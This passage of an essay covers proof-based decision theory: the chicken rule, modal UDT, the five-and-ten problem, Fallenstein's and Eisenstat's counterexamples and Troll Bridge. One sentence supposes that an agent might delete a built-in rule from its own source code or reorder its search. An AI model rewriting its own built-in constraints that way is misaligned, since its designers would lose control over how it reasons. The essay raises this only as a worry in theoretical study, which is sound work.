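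One of Slepnev's readers proposed a milder rule than defying the proof, in which the agent ignores any action that PA refutes. Nesov answered that PA's proofs would then determine the agent's choice. If PA proves that the agent will take some action, the agent takes it regardless of its consequences. In the five-and-ten problem, this can lead the agent to take the worse option. Suppose the agent rules out refuted actions, picks the best of the rest, and takes the five if nothing is left. If PA refutes the ten, the agent takes the five, either as the only remaining action or as the fallback. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it refutes the ten, and the agent takes the five.

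Another reader suggested ignoring an implication if its shortest proof starts by proving that the agent won't take the action. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Neither of his lemmas depends on the order in which an agent goes through proofs, but one would need to know that order exactly to show that an agent modified in this way behaves well.

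### Doing without the oracle

No real program has a halting oracle, but Nesov also gives a finite version of the rule. Suppose the agent searches proofs in order of length, and the natural proofs that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000 have length at most L. The agent finds both once it has checked every proof of length up to L, so it only has to avoid spurious proofs of length up to L.

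If there were also a proof of length at most L that one box gives 0, combining it with the natural proof would give a refutation of action 1 only a few steps longer than 2L. So before it chooses, the agent searches all proofs up to slightly more than 2L, and if it finds a prediction about its action, it does the opposite. Since PA is sound, it never finds one, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less.

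This repair requires the designer to know L. A commenter noted that the length of the search is part of the agent's source code, so a longer search could make proofs about the agent longer and thus raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs contain nothing about how the agent works, but in general the designer needs a bound on L that still holds after the search is extended.

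Slepnev preferred the oracle because the length limit in his 2010 agent was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the universe program alone. The oracle version defines optimal choice more cleanly, because the agent returns whichever action PA proves optimal, if any.

### Agents that know their own search order

Benson-Tilsen studied an agent that knows the order of its search and does not use the chicken rule. The agent, described in the previous section, goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one the oracle confirms.

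He proves exactly when this agent fails. PA always proves the true payoff of an action, so the agent can record a different one only if PA proves both and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, and the agent records the first one it checks.

With two actions, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the worse action's true payoff and first-listed payoff are both higher than the better action's first-listed payoff. In that case, if PA refutes the better action, the agent records the first-listed payoff for it and takes the worse action, because either payoff it could have recorded for the worse action is higher. So the agent doesn't take the better action if PA refutes it, and by Löb's theorem PA does refute it.

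In the example from the previous section, the list for the five begins with its true payoff, 5, and the list for the ten begins with 0. Suppose instead that the list for the five begins with 0 and the list for the ten begins with 3. The agent then takes the ten, although it records a spurious payoff of 0 for the five. This is luck, because whoever wrote the lists didn't know the true payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen's repair begins every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. Suppose each list begins with ∞ and PA refutes some action. The agent records ∞ for that action, so it takes an action for which it has recorded ∞. No action really gives ∞, so PA must have refuted the action that the agent takes, which would make PA unsound. PA therefore refutes no action, and the agent records only true payoffs.

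He also shows that no other choice of first payoffs is safe for every universe. One action's list has the lowest first payoff. If some possible payoff is higher, another action might truly give it. That other action's first-listed payoff is no lower either, so (again leaving ties aside) the agent never takes the action with the lowest first payoff, however good it really is. This result covers only agents that search through fixed lists with an oracle, but for them it makes the chicken rule the only possible repair.

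### Modal UDT

Putting the best payoff first leads to a simpler agent. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, write it as a loop over outcomes and actions:

```
def A():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=o": return a
    return a default action
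```

The version in provability logic is called modal UDT. Soares and Fallenstein apply the loop to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The agent first looks for an action that provably gives 3 and finds none, since the copy always does the same as the agent. It then looks for one that provably gives 2, finds that cooperating does, and cooperates.

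The loop has no chicken rule, but it behaves as though it had one. Suppose PA refutes an action a. Then PA proves that a leads to every outcome, including the best one, so the agent stops while it is still looking for the best outcome. It returns either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Because PA is sound, the agent can't return a, and the other action does lead to the best outcome. If PA refutes none of the agent's actions, every implication the agent finds is genuine.

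In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev (2017, again posting as cousin_it) at first said that this design makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein corrected this in a comment using the five-and-ten problem. If the agent considers the ten before the five, PA can prove that it takes the ten. PA then also proves the spurious implication that taking the five gives 10. This is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome.

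The smallest example in cousin_it's post shows how provability logic handles such agents. The agent's action is a sentence A, and the agent wants a sentence O to be true. It makes A true if PA proves that A implies O, and false otherwise, so A ↔ □(A → O). If O is A, the implication is trivially provable, and A and O are both true. If O is ¬A, then A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, and the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. By the fixed-point theorem, the only solution is A ↔ □⊥. Since PA is consistent, A is false and O is true, so the agent gets what it wants in both cases.

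However, this protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low and use the loop to find what its best option would have been. High gives 3, Med gives 2 and Low gives 1. If the loop checks Med before High, it returns Med, because PA proves that the program doesn't return Med and therefore proves that if the program returns Med, it gets 3. The program doesn't respond to proofs about itself, so PA can prove that it doesn't take its other actions. They find this troubling in a method meant to identify the best available action.

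### Where the agent takes the other action

The repaired agent never takes the five, but it assigns a payoff of 5 to doing so. Explaining this number requires models of PA, which are structures in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models an extra number counts as the code of a proof of 0=1, so □⊥ is true there. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA.

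If PA doesn't refute the five, there is therefore a model in which the agent takes the five. The agent's code is the same in that model, but what the model counts as provable can differ. The levels from the first section show how this works, since each level describes the provability facts in some models of PA. Here is the agent with the explicit chicken rule, checking the five before the ten:

| Level | PA "proves" it won't take the five | PA "proves" it won't take the ten | Action | Payoff |
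|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | five | 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | ten | 10 |
| 2 and above | no | no | ten | 10 |

At level 0 every sentence counts as provable, so the chicken rule makes the agent take the five. At level 1 a sentence counts as provable if it is true at level 0, so "the agent doesn't take the ten" counts as provable, and the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten. From level 2 on, PA refutes neither action, so the agent compares payoffs and takes the ten, as it does in the real world.

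The agent takes the five only at level 0, where PA "proves" that it doesn't. If the agent checked the ten first, it would take the five at level 1 instead. At that level PA is consistent but falsely "proves" its own inconsistency, and it still "proves" that the agent won't take the five. Modal UDT takes the same actions as in the table if it considers the five first.

In this problem, the strange models do no harm. The universe pays 5 for taking the five whatever PA can prove, so the payoff at level 0 is the one we would expect. But if the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, or on what PA can prove about the agent, an action can have one payoff in these models and a different one in the real world, and the agent would use the one in the models. The decision problems in the next section rely on this difference.

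### Complaints about the rule

Someone on LessWrong complained in 2013 that the order in which the agent checks its actions affects the outcome but shouldn't. Suppose two agents with the chicken rule play a Prisoner's Dilemma and differ only in that one checks defecting first and the other checks cooperating first. At level 0 each takes the action it checks first, so the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. At level 1 they swap actions. At level 2 each has found a payoff of 3 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so both defect and get 1. Defecting now has different payoffs at different levels, so PA can't prove a single payoff for it, and both agents give up from level 3 on. They would have cooperated if they had checked their actions in the same order.

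Slepnev had already told a reader of his original post that he claimed the result only for identical agents and had no good solution for other cases. That is a fair answer to the charge that the proof is wrong. But the complaint still shows that the condition is strict, since a difference unrelated to the payoffs is enough to prevent cooperation.

Benson-Tilsen worries that an agent with the chicken rule deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule from its source code if it could. He also found the rule hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Nesov's account partly addresses the first worry. The agent gives up the ability to prove "I will cooperate" before it chooses, but it can still prove "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates", which is what it needs to choose. Modal UDT also has no separate chicken rule to delete, although an agent that could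 rewrite itself might still change the order of the loop.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that spurious proofs can get past the rule. Imagine an agent that pictures a number only just before choosing it. We might prove from its brain scans that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will choose the five. We could also prove that if it chooses the ten, it pictures a 10. If we then assume it chooses the ten, it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, so we can derive any payoff for the ten. The post gives a second version in which a predictor's output replaces the mental picture. It claims that the rule doesn't help in either case because the agent never proves anything about its choice, only about things that go along with it.

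But the rule applies to everything PA proves, by whatever route. If PA proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that choosing the ten means picturing a 10, then PA can prove in one more step that the agent doesn't choose the ten. The oracle reports that proof and the agent chooses the ten. So if PA is sound, it can't prove which number the agent will picture. Nesov's finite version works in the same way if the search is long enough to include the extra step.

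Brain scans raise a different problem because they are observations, not theorems of PA, so an agent that uses them has to add them to its axioms. If they are all accurate, the enlarged theory is sound and the reply still holds. But if a faulty scan implies that the agent won't walk off a cliff, the chicken rule makes it walk off. Soundness is easy to accept for PA but much harder to accept for a theory that includes everything an agent believes about the world.

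*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* also calls the rule a hack, since it avoids one contradiction without saying how to construct counterfactuals. Nesov at first thought the rule did provide a general way to construct them, because PA refutes no action, so adding "the agent takes this action" to PA gives a consistent theory for every action. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse would give much the same result, but that requires already knowing where in the world the agent is. The rule does give each action a single provable payoff in problems like Newcomb's and five-and-ten. But for the action the agent rejects, that payoff comes from models in which PA "proves" something false about the agent, and the rule gives no reason to think this is what would have happened.

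## Decision problems that punish an agent for inconsistency

The repaired agent evaluates the action it rejects using models in which PA "proves" something false about the agent. If the payoff depends on what PA proves, the better action can have a low payoff in exactly those models, even though its payoff in reality would be high.

Fallenstein built the first problem of this kind. Eisenstat built the second, as a counterexample to a conjecture that Garrabrant had written up after a MIRI workshop. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, people called the conjecture the "trolljecture", and Fallenstein pointed out another counterexample, which was the problem from Fallenstein's earlier post. Troll Bridge is Eisenstat's idea with a story added, and most people know it from Demski's 2019 account.

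### A penalty for the action PA rules out

Fallenstein's problem differs from the five-and-ten problem in one way. Action 2 always gives 5. Action 1 gives 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives 0.

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 1": return 0
    return 10
```

If a stands for "the agent takes action 1", the payoff is 10 when a ∧ ¬□¬a is true, 0 when a ∧ □¬a is true, and 5 when a is false.

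Action 1 is the better choice. PA is sound, so an agent never takes action 1 if PA proves that it won't, and therefore no agent ever gets the payoff of 0. A program that returns 1 without reasoning gets 10, because PA could prove that the program doesn't return 1 only if PA were inconsistent.

Modal UDT goes through payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that provably gives that payoff. If it checks action 1 before action 2 at each payoff, it takes action 2.

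1. Suppose PA proves that action 1 gives 0, and suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. PA proves from the text of U() that action 2 gives 5, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. It can have taken action 1 only because PA proves that action 1 gives 10, or that it gives 5.
3. Either proof conflicts with the proof that action 1 gives 0, because U() returns only one number. So PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
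4. U() therefore pays 0 for action 1.

If PA proves that action 1 gives 0, then action 1 gives 0. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that action 1 gives 0. But action 1 gives 0 only when PA has proved that the agent won't take it, so if the agent did take it, PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

The agent can't tell from its proofs that anything is wrong. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, just as it does in problems where the agent chooses well. Fallenstein thought this was the real reason to care about the example. An agent that can't prove anything about its options at least shows that it can't handle the problem.

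Fallenstein remarked that modal UDT still takes action 2 if it reasons in a theory stronger than PA, but also that the proof works only for PA, so the problem would have to change to match a stronger agent. These remarks conflict. The levels from the first section resolve this conflict, provided that an agent reasoning in PA+1 ignores level 0 when it looks at the lower levels. The penalty still depends on PA in every column of this table.

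| Level | PA, action 1 checked first | PA, action 2 checked first | PA+1, action 1 checked first | PA+1, action 2 checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 |
| 1 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 0 | action 1, gets 10 | action 2, gets 5 |
| 2 | action 2, gets 5 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 10 | action 1, gets 0 |
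| 3 and above | action 2, gets 5 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 10 | action 2, gets 5 |

The last row shows what actually happens. The second remark is right for Fallenstein's agent, which checks action 1 first, because moving to PA+1 gets it the 10. But the first remark is right for an agent that checks action 2 first, because that agent still takes action 2 in PA+n for every n. It takes action 1 only at a level where PA also "proves" that it won't, so it incurs the penalty.

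If the penalty depends on what PA+1 proves instead of what PA proves, the agent in the third column goes back to taking action 2.

### Eisenstat's universe

PA proves many implications whose "if" part is false, and some of them are spurious. Garrabrant conjectured that proof length separates these from the ones that correctly describe what would have happened. Under the conjecture, ψ counts as a genuine consequence of φ if PA proves that φ implies ψ and either doesn't prove that φ implies not-ψ or needs a much longer proof to do so.

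The version of Eisenstat's universe in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* checks only whether PA is consistent and doesn't refer to proofs about the agent.

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves a contradiction: return 0
    return 10

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10": return 1
    return 2
```

The agent is a simplified modal UDT. Action 2 clearly gives 5, so once the agent fails to prove that action 1 gives 10, it has no reason to search further.

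PA proves that action 1 gives 0. Eisenstat's argument uses Gödel's second theorem in place of Löb's:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise U() would have returned 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10". PA can check that proof and read the agent's code, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Since PA is consistent, it can't also refute this. So adding the supposition in step 1 to PA gives a consistent theory.
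4. Steps 1 to 3 are an argument inside that very theory, PA plus the supposition. It proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
5. If PA plus the supposition is inconsistent, PA refutes the supposition. In other words, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

PA doesn't prove the opposite. In some models of PA, PA is "inconsistent", so the agent's search succeeds trivially, and it takes action 1 and gets 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

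Most people would expect the agent to get 10 and PA to be consistent. Eisenstat allows that someone might give both answers some probability. He finds it surprising that an account of counterfactuals would give the less natural answer with certainty, and he attributes this to the step that infers the proof search's success from the action it caused.

The part of the conjecture about proof length doesn't help. If the agent searches only proofs of length up to n, the argument that action 1 gives 0 still works, and its length grows only like the logarithm of n, which is about what it takes to write n down. PA can now also prove that action 1 gives 10, by running the agent, showing that it takes action 2, and concluding that anything follows from its taking action 1. But that proof has to be longer than n, or the agent would find it and take action 1. The conjecture therefore selects the shorter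 proof, that action 1 gives 0.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a second attempt, which used proof length to define a distance. It came out of conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. According to an update at the top, this version fails too, because of another counterexample from Eisenstat.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* turns the abstract example into the story from the start of the first section. Demski thinks the story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, though he isn't sure. He wrote the post partly because the original was hard to understand, and hard to find for anyone who searched for "troll bridge". Written as programs, the problem and the agent look like this:

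```
def U():
    if A() == "cross" and PA proves a contradiction: return -10
    if A() == "cross": return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=cross → U()=10":  return "cross"
    if PA proves "A()=stream → U()=10": return "stream"
    if PA proves "A()=cross → U()=0":   return "cross"
    if PA proves "A()=stream → U()=0":  return "stream"
    return "stream"
```

The agent is again modal UDT, which has built-in protection against the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. PA still proves that crossing gives −10.

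Let C be the sentence "the agent crosses", and let φ be the implication C → U()=−10. We want to show that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose □φ, that is, PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose C, that is, the agent crosses.
3. The agent returns "cross" only at its first or third test. So PA proves that crossing gives 10, or PA proves that crossing gives 0.
4. By step 1, PA also proves that crossing gives −10. U() returns only one number, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross: □¬C.
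5. If PA proves ¬C, it proves every implication that starts with C, including "C → U()=10". So □(C → U()=10), and by D3, □□(C → U()=10).
6. The agent's first test makes it cross whenever PA proves "C → U()=10", and PA can prove this fact about the code. With step 5, this gives □C.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give □⊥.
8. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U()=−10.
9. Steps 2 to 8 show that C implies U()=−10, which is φ. Together with step 1, this gives □φ → φ.

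PA can carry out all nine steps, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ.

The agent now runs its tests. If the first or the third succeeded, PA would prove a second payoff for crossing and, by steps 4 to 7, would be inconsistent. PA is consistent, so both tests fail. PA proves that the stream gives 0, and the agent wades through it.

Demski's published sketch makes the two suppositions in the opposite order. It first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A reader named Stuart objected that this step isn't valid in general. It infers "A implies B" from "A implies (□B → B)". If A is the sentence □B → B itself, the premise is trivially true for every B, but the conclusion becomes "(□B → B) implies B", which PA can't prove in general. When B is ⊥, that conclusion is equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent.

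Stuart also suggested a patch that lets the inner box mean provability in PA with A added as an axiom. Proving B from PA plus A is the same as proving A → B from PA, so the patch replaces □B with □(A → B). The sketch already uses □(A → B), because its second supposition is that PA proves "crossing gives −10", not that PA proves "the payoff is −10". Every step of the sketch can therefore stay, as long as the suppositions are made in the order above, so that nothing is still assumed when Löb's theorem is applied.

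The sketch also skips from step 4 to step 7. Its stated reason that PA is inconsistent is that crossing has two payoffs, but two payoffs only show that PA proves the agent won't cross. One reader filled the gap with steps 5 and 6. Another argued by contradiction that if PA is consistent, it can't prove in advance that the agent won't cross, so a PA that does prove this is inconsistent. That argument also relies on the agent's code making it cross when PA proves it won't. Eisenstat had needed a similar step in an early version of his own counterexample. When Fallenstein asked whether the argument implicitly assumed that PA is sound, Eisenstat gave the same answer as in steps 5 and 6, with the chicken rule in place of the first test.

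### Checking the result with a fixed point

Provability logic gives the same result without a separate appeal to Löb's theorem. Let c stand for "the agent crosses". If the agent crosses, it gets 10 exactly when PA is consistent, so the first test is whether PA proves c → ¬□⊥.

The third test never makes a difference. It asks whether PA proves that crossing gives 0, but crossing never gives 0, so this amounts to asking whether PA proves ¬c. If PA did, it would also prove c → ¬□⊥, and the agent would already have crossed at the first test. The agent's whole behaviour therefore comes down to

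c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥).

Every c on the right is inside the box, so by the fixed-point theorem there is exactly one solution, c ↔ □⊥. We can check this by substituting □⊥ for c on the right, which gives □(□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The part in brackets is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the whole formula means that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove, this holds exactly when PA is inconsistent.

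| Level | □⊥ | c | c → ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 and above | false | false | true |

At level 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent crosses, and the bridge blows up. At every higher level, the agent finds this one bad crossing below it and declines to cross.

So the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent doesn't cross and gets 0. A program that crosses unconditionally gets 10.

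Eisenstat's simpler agent satisfies the same equation with "takes action 1" in place of "crosses", so this calculation also applies to his universe, with different numbers.

### Stronger agents and matched trolls

One might expect an agent that already believes in PA's consistency to cross, and it does. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 while the troll still tests PA. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥. The equation becomes

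c ↔ □(¬□⊥ → (c → ¬□⊥)).

The formula in brackets is a tautology, so PA proves it, and c is true. The agent has PA's consistency as an axiom, proves in a line or two that crossing gives 10, and crosses safely.

Now let the troll test PA+1 instead. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ leads to a contradiction, which is □□⊥. The equation is now

c ↔ □(¬□⊥ → (c → ¬□□⊥)),

and its solution is c ↔ □□⊥. The agent crosses only if its own theory is inconsistent, so it goes back to the stream.

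In general, suppose the agent reasons in PA+n and the troll tests PA+m. The bridge blows up at levels 0 to m and holds at every higher level. At any level, the agent considers only lower levels that are at least n. None exist at levels 0 to n, so every statement counts as provable there and the agent crosses.

- If n is greater than m, the first crossing the agent ever looks at is the one at level n, where the bridge holds. It keeps crossing at every level.
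- If n is at most m, the bridge blows up in the crossing at level n. The agent sees this from level n+1 on and never crosses again.

An agent therefore crosses exactly when its theory is stronger than the one the troll tests. The troll's designer can read n from the agent's source code and set m = n, so no choice of n is safe. The program that always crosses gets 10 with every one of these trolls, since every PA+m is consistent.

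### The agent's default action

Stuart also worried that the argument depends too much on the agent's last line. If that line were "cross", he thought, the agent could cross without having proved that crossing is good. Crossing would then no longer imply that PA had proved something it shouldn't, and the argument would fail.

Demski gave two answers in *Troll Bridge* and its comments. The first was that if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right last line, somebody has to know in advance which line is right, which he thought impossible. The second was to adapt the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by reaching its last line. In the story, the troll punishes agents that cross "for a dumb reason", and running out of ideas is arguably one. Demski added that he had not checked the proof for this version in detail.

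For the agent above, though, the last line doesn't matter. PA always proves that the stream gives 0, so the fourth test succeeds whenever the earlier ones fail, and the agent never reaches the last line. Changing that line to "cross" still gives the solution c ↔ □⊥. Stuart also proposed an agent that works through every possible payoff from highest to lowest, so that it never uses the default. Demski went through the proof for that agent and found that it still refuses to cross, and Stuart agreed.

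The order of the tests does matter. Suppose the agent checks the stream before the bridge at each payoff. If PA is inconsistent, the first test succeeds and the agent takes the stream. So if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge holds. This argument is short, doesn't need Löb's theorem, and can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that crossing gives 10. The first test, whether the stream gives 10, fails. If PA proved that the stream gives 10, it would also prove that the agent crosses, and hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The second test, whether crossing gives 10, succeeds, so the agent crosses and gets 10. In symbols, the solution has changed from c ↔ □⊥ to c ↔ ¬□⊥.

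This agent doesn't deserve credit for better judgment, because "if I cross, PA is consistent" is no more sensible as a claim about the effects of crossing than "if I cross, PA is inconsistent". Which of them PA proves depends on what the agent would do if everything were provable. The programmer determined that, probably without noticing, by listing one action before the other.

Demski's adapted troll doesn't stop this agent, which never reaches its last line either, but Fallenstein's penalty does. With this penalty, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves that the agent won't cross. The agent that checks the stream first now takes the stream at level 0. At level 1 it crosses, and the bridge blows up because PA "proves" there that it won't. From level 2 on it takes the stream. The agent that checks the bridge first also refuses to cross, so this troll stops both agents.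 The program that always crosses still gets 10.

Some agents do have crossing as their default. The simplest takes the stream if PA proves that crossing gives −10, and otherwise crosses. It never crosses when it faces the original troll. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, the agent takes the stream, so "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is true because the agent doesn't cross. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement. The agent would avoid a safe bridge with no troll for the same reason, since it is the agent from the five-and-ten problem in a new setting.

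Demski calls this a catch-22. Without something like the chicken rule, an agent is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but the rule makes it act strangely in the models where PA is wrong about the agent, and a troll can penalize that behavior. He doesn't advocate simply dropping the rule, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. An agent without the rule would need another way to reject spurious proofs, which he suggests might require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

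## The view that the agent is not at fault

The proof-based agent does worse at Troll Bridge than a program that always crosses. Some defenders hold that the agent's belief about crossing is correct, given what kind of agent it is. Others hold that every decision theory does badly on some problem, so this loss does not count against proof-based decision theory in particular.

### An agent that is right about itself

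The fixed-point calculation showed that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Someone who has read the agent's code and then sees the agent step onto the bridge should therefore conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent has read the same code and draws the same conclusion.

Gurkenglas, who proposed the probabilistic version of the five-and-ten problem, defended this reasoning as sane in the comments on *Troll Bridge*. To cross, the agent must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

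The refusal to cross is also easy to excuse. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove that it is, and the agent acts only on proof. One defender compared it to an agent that does nothing until it is sure its logic is consistent. Such an agent would never act, because the certainty it is looking for doesn't exist, but it would not be making a mistake. Demski accepts this much but objects to the agent's reason for refusing. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and he thinks it should be uncertain.

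Another reader also defended the certainty. He suggested that we work out what would be true if an undecided statement held by adding the statement as an axiom. For example, ZF set theory neither proves nor refutes the axiom of choice, so the counterfactual in which choice holds is ZF with choice added. Similarly, PA neither proves nor refutes "the agent crosses". Adding that sentence gives the same theory as adding □⊥, because PA proves the two equivalent, and the bridge blows up in every model of that theory. The reader thought the agent was unreasonable only in its extreme caution.

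This is a coherent account of what the agent computes, but the analogy with set theory is weaker than it looks. Most mathematicians use the axiom of choice, and it is not known to be false, whereas □⊥ is false of the natural numbers. Everyone in the discussion assumes this when they say that the agent could have crossed safely. Adding □⊥ gives a consistent but unsound theory, and it takes a further argument to show that such a theory describes what would have happened.

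Another reader thought the agent's "if" statement was right for an observer to use but wrong for the agent to use while deciding. In his view, an agent that is deciding should consider only the causal effects of crossing, not whatever else crossing would imply. Demski replied that this was exactly the problem he was pointing at.

### Whether the agent controls the consistency of PA

Demski's main complaint in *Troll Bridge* is that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. Whether PA is consistent is a mathematical fact, which the agent can't change by crossing the bridge. Demski has met supporters of proof-based decision theory who think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe it has this control. They conclude that its reasoning isn't bad and that the troll is unfair. He says that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost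 entirely on whether the agent's belief makes sense.

Some readers denied that the agent claims any such control. One pointed out that the influence runs the other way, since an inconsistent PA would prove that crossing is good, which would make the agent cross. Another described an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether it chooses to be insane by choosing to jump.

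Demski answered that he was describing how the agent chooses, which doesn't require the agent to have any view about causes. The agent picks an action by checking what each one implies. If it stays off the bridge because crossing implies an inconsistency, it behaves as though staying off could prevent the inconsistency. So he and these readers agree about what causes what, but disagree about whether an agent may choose an action based on an implication that runs from the action back to its cause.

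The reader with the roof example suggested forbidding backwards reasoning by adding a causal ordering to the logic and having the agent accept a proof about payoffs only if it never runs backwards in that ordering. Another exchange tested whether this rule would forbid too much. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason, "If I cross, I must have proved that it's safe, so it is safe." This reasoning also runs backwards and seems sensible, but the agent doesn't need it. Because the bridge is safe if its safety is provable, PA proves by Löb's theorem that it is safe, without mentioning the agent.

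The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. The reply was that knowing this equivalence isn't enough to justify crossing. If I know that a bridge is unsafe and that I won't cross it, I also know that it is safe if and only if I cross it, and I should still stay off. That is correct, but the equivalence in the reply holds only because both halves happen to be false, while the link is part of how the suggested bridge works, like the link between the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. A ban on backward reasoning would need a rule to distinguish these cases, and the exchange stopped before anyone offered one.

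One defender accepted that the agent can control the consistency of PA, and wrote a speech in which the agent says that everything else can too. Suppose you reason in PA and see a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling at the same moment. PA is then inconsistent, the agent argues, and you think this can't happen only because it would be a contradiction, which you can't rule out in PA. It says that it makes PA inconsistent in the same way if its source code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway. The defender wasn't sure he believed the agent, but didn't find its view obviously worse than Demski's.

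Demski objected to the ball example. PA proves ¬(A ∧ ¬A) for every sentence A, so an agent reasoning in PA can deny that the ball both stops and keeps rolling without knowing whether PA is consistent. The defender answered that consistency can be expressed in two ways. One is the collection of all sentences ¬(A ∧ ¬A), each of which PA proves. The other, which the troll tests, is ¬□⊥. This is a statement about code numbers of proofs, and PA doesn't prove it.

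I think this distinction helps Demski more than the defender. Even in a model of PA where □⊥ is true, a ball either stops or keeps rolling. The model is strange because it has an extra "number" coding a proof of 0=1, and a ball can't create that number by behaving strangely.

Demski said he had no direct objection to the idea that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing what PA proves it won't do, but he raised two indirect ones. First, it seemed absurd to him that crossing would definitely destroy the bridge, and more absurd that the agent believes this, in a sense, only because it believes it. Second, agents that reason this way get poor results. The defender replied to the charge of circularity that facts about what the agent believes are themselves theorems of PA, so the agent may use them like any other theorems. He granted that the outcome looks bad, but doubted that the agent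 was doing anything wrong.

The charge of circularity is harder to make against Gurkenglas's version of the argument than against Demski's proof. Demski's proof assumes that the agent has proved that crossing is bad, and Gurkenglas's version doesn't need that assumption. Gurkenglas's version still depends on self-reference, because it uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the self-reference concerns consistency, and the agent's judgment that crossing is bad appears only as the conclusion.

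### The chess example

Demski tried to show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning by moving it to a chessboard. Suppose a player believes that only poor players move their queen into danger. The player can now put the queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons as follows:

- Only a poor player would make this move.
- A poor player wouldn't manage the rest of the checkmate.
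- So if I make this move, I will go wrong later and lose the checkmate.
- So I won't make this move.

According to Demski, the player's mistake is to treat the move as evidence of poor play before working out where it leads. A player who reasons this way may avoid a move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

Demski's opponent in the comments on *Troll Bridge* argued that a player who has some evidence that a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate, but can't prove it, may sensibly trust the rule that such sacrifices usually fail. He added that if a player can prove that the sacrifice fails, then it does fail. He asked for a game like chess in which an agent that demands proof does worse than some other agent. Demski suggested a game in which the other player is the troll and defeats a certain strategy whenever he thinks the agent chose it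 for a dumb reason. But this game has the same structure as Troll Bridge, so it adds no independent evidence.

The opponent then gave a case in which it makes sense to treat a move as evidence of poor play. Three subroutines vote on each move, and nobody knows how much weight each vote carries. Johnny plays good chess, Timmy likes moving big pieces, and Spike tries to win given how the other two behave. Moves A and B both begin a gambit that Johnny could win 80% of the time if it played alone, while move C would win 75% of the time. Timmy would ruin the gambit, and it gives no support to A, a little to B and full support to C.

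Johnny rates A and B equally, but Spike should support A and oppose B. If B wins the vote, Timmy's support may have made the difference, so Timmy probably has enough weight to ruin later moves. Spike reasons from "we chose B" to "we will play badly", which is the type of inference Demski had criticised.

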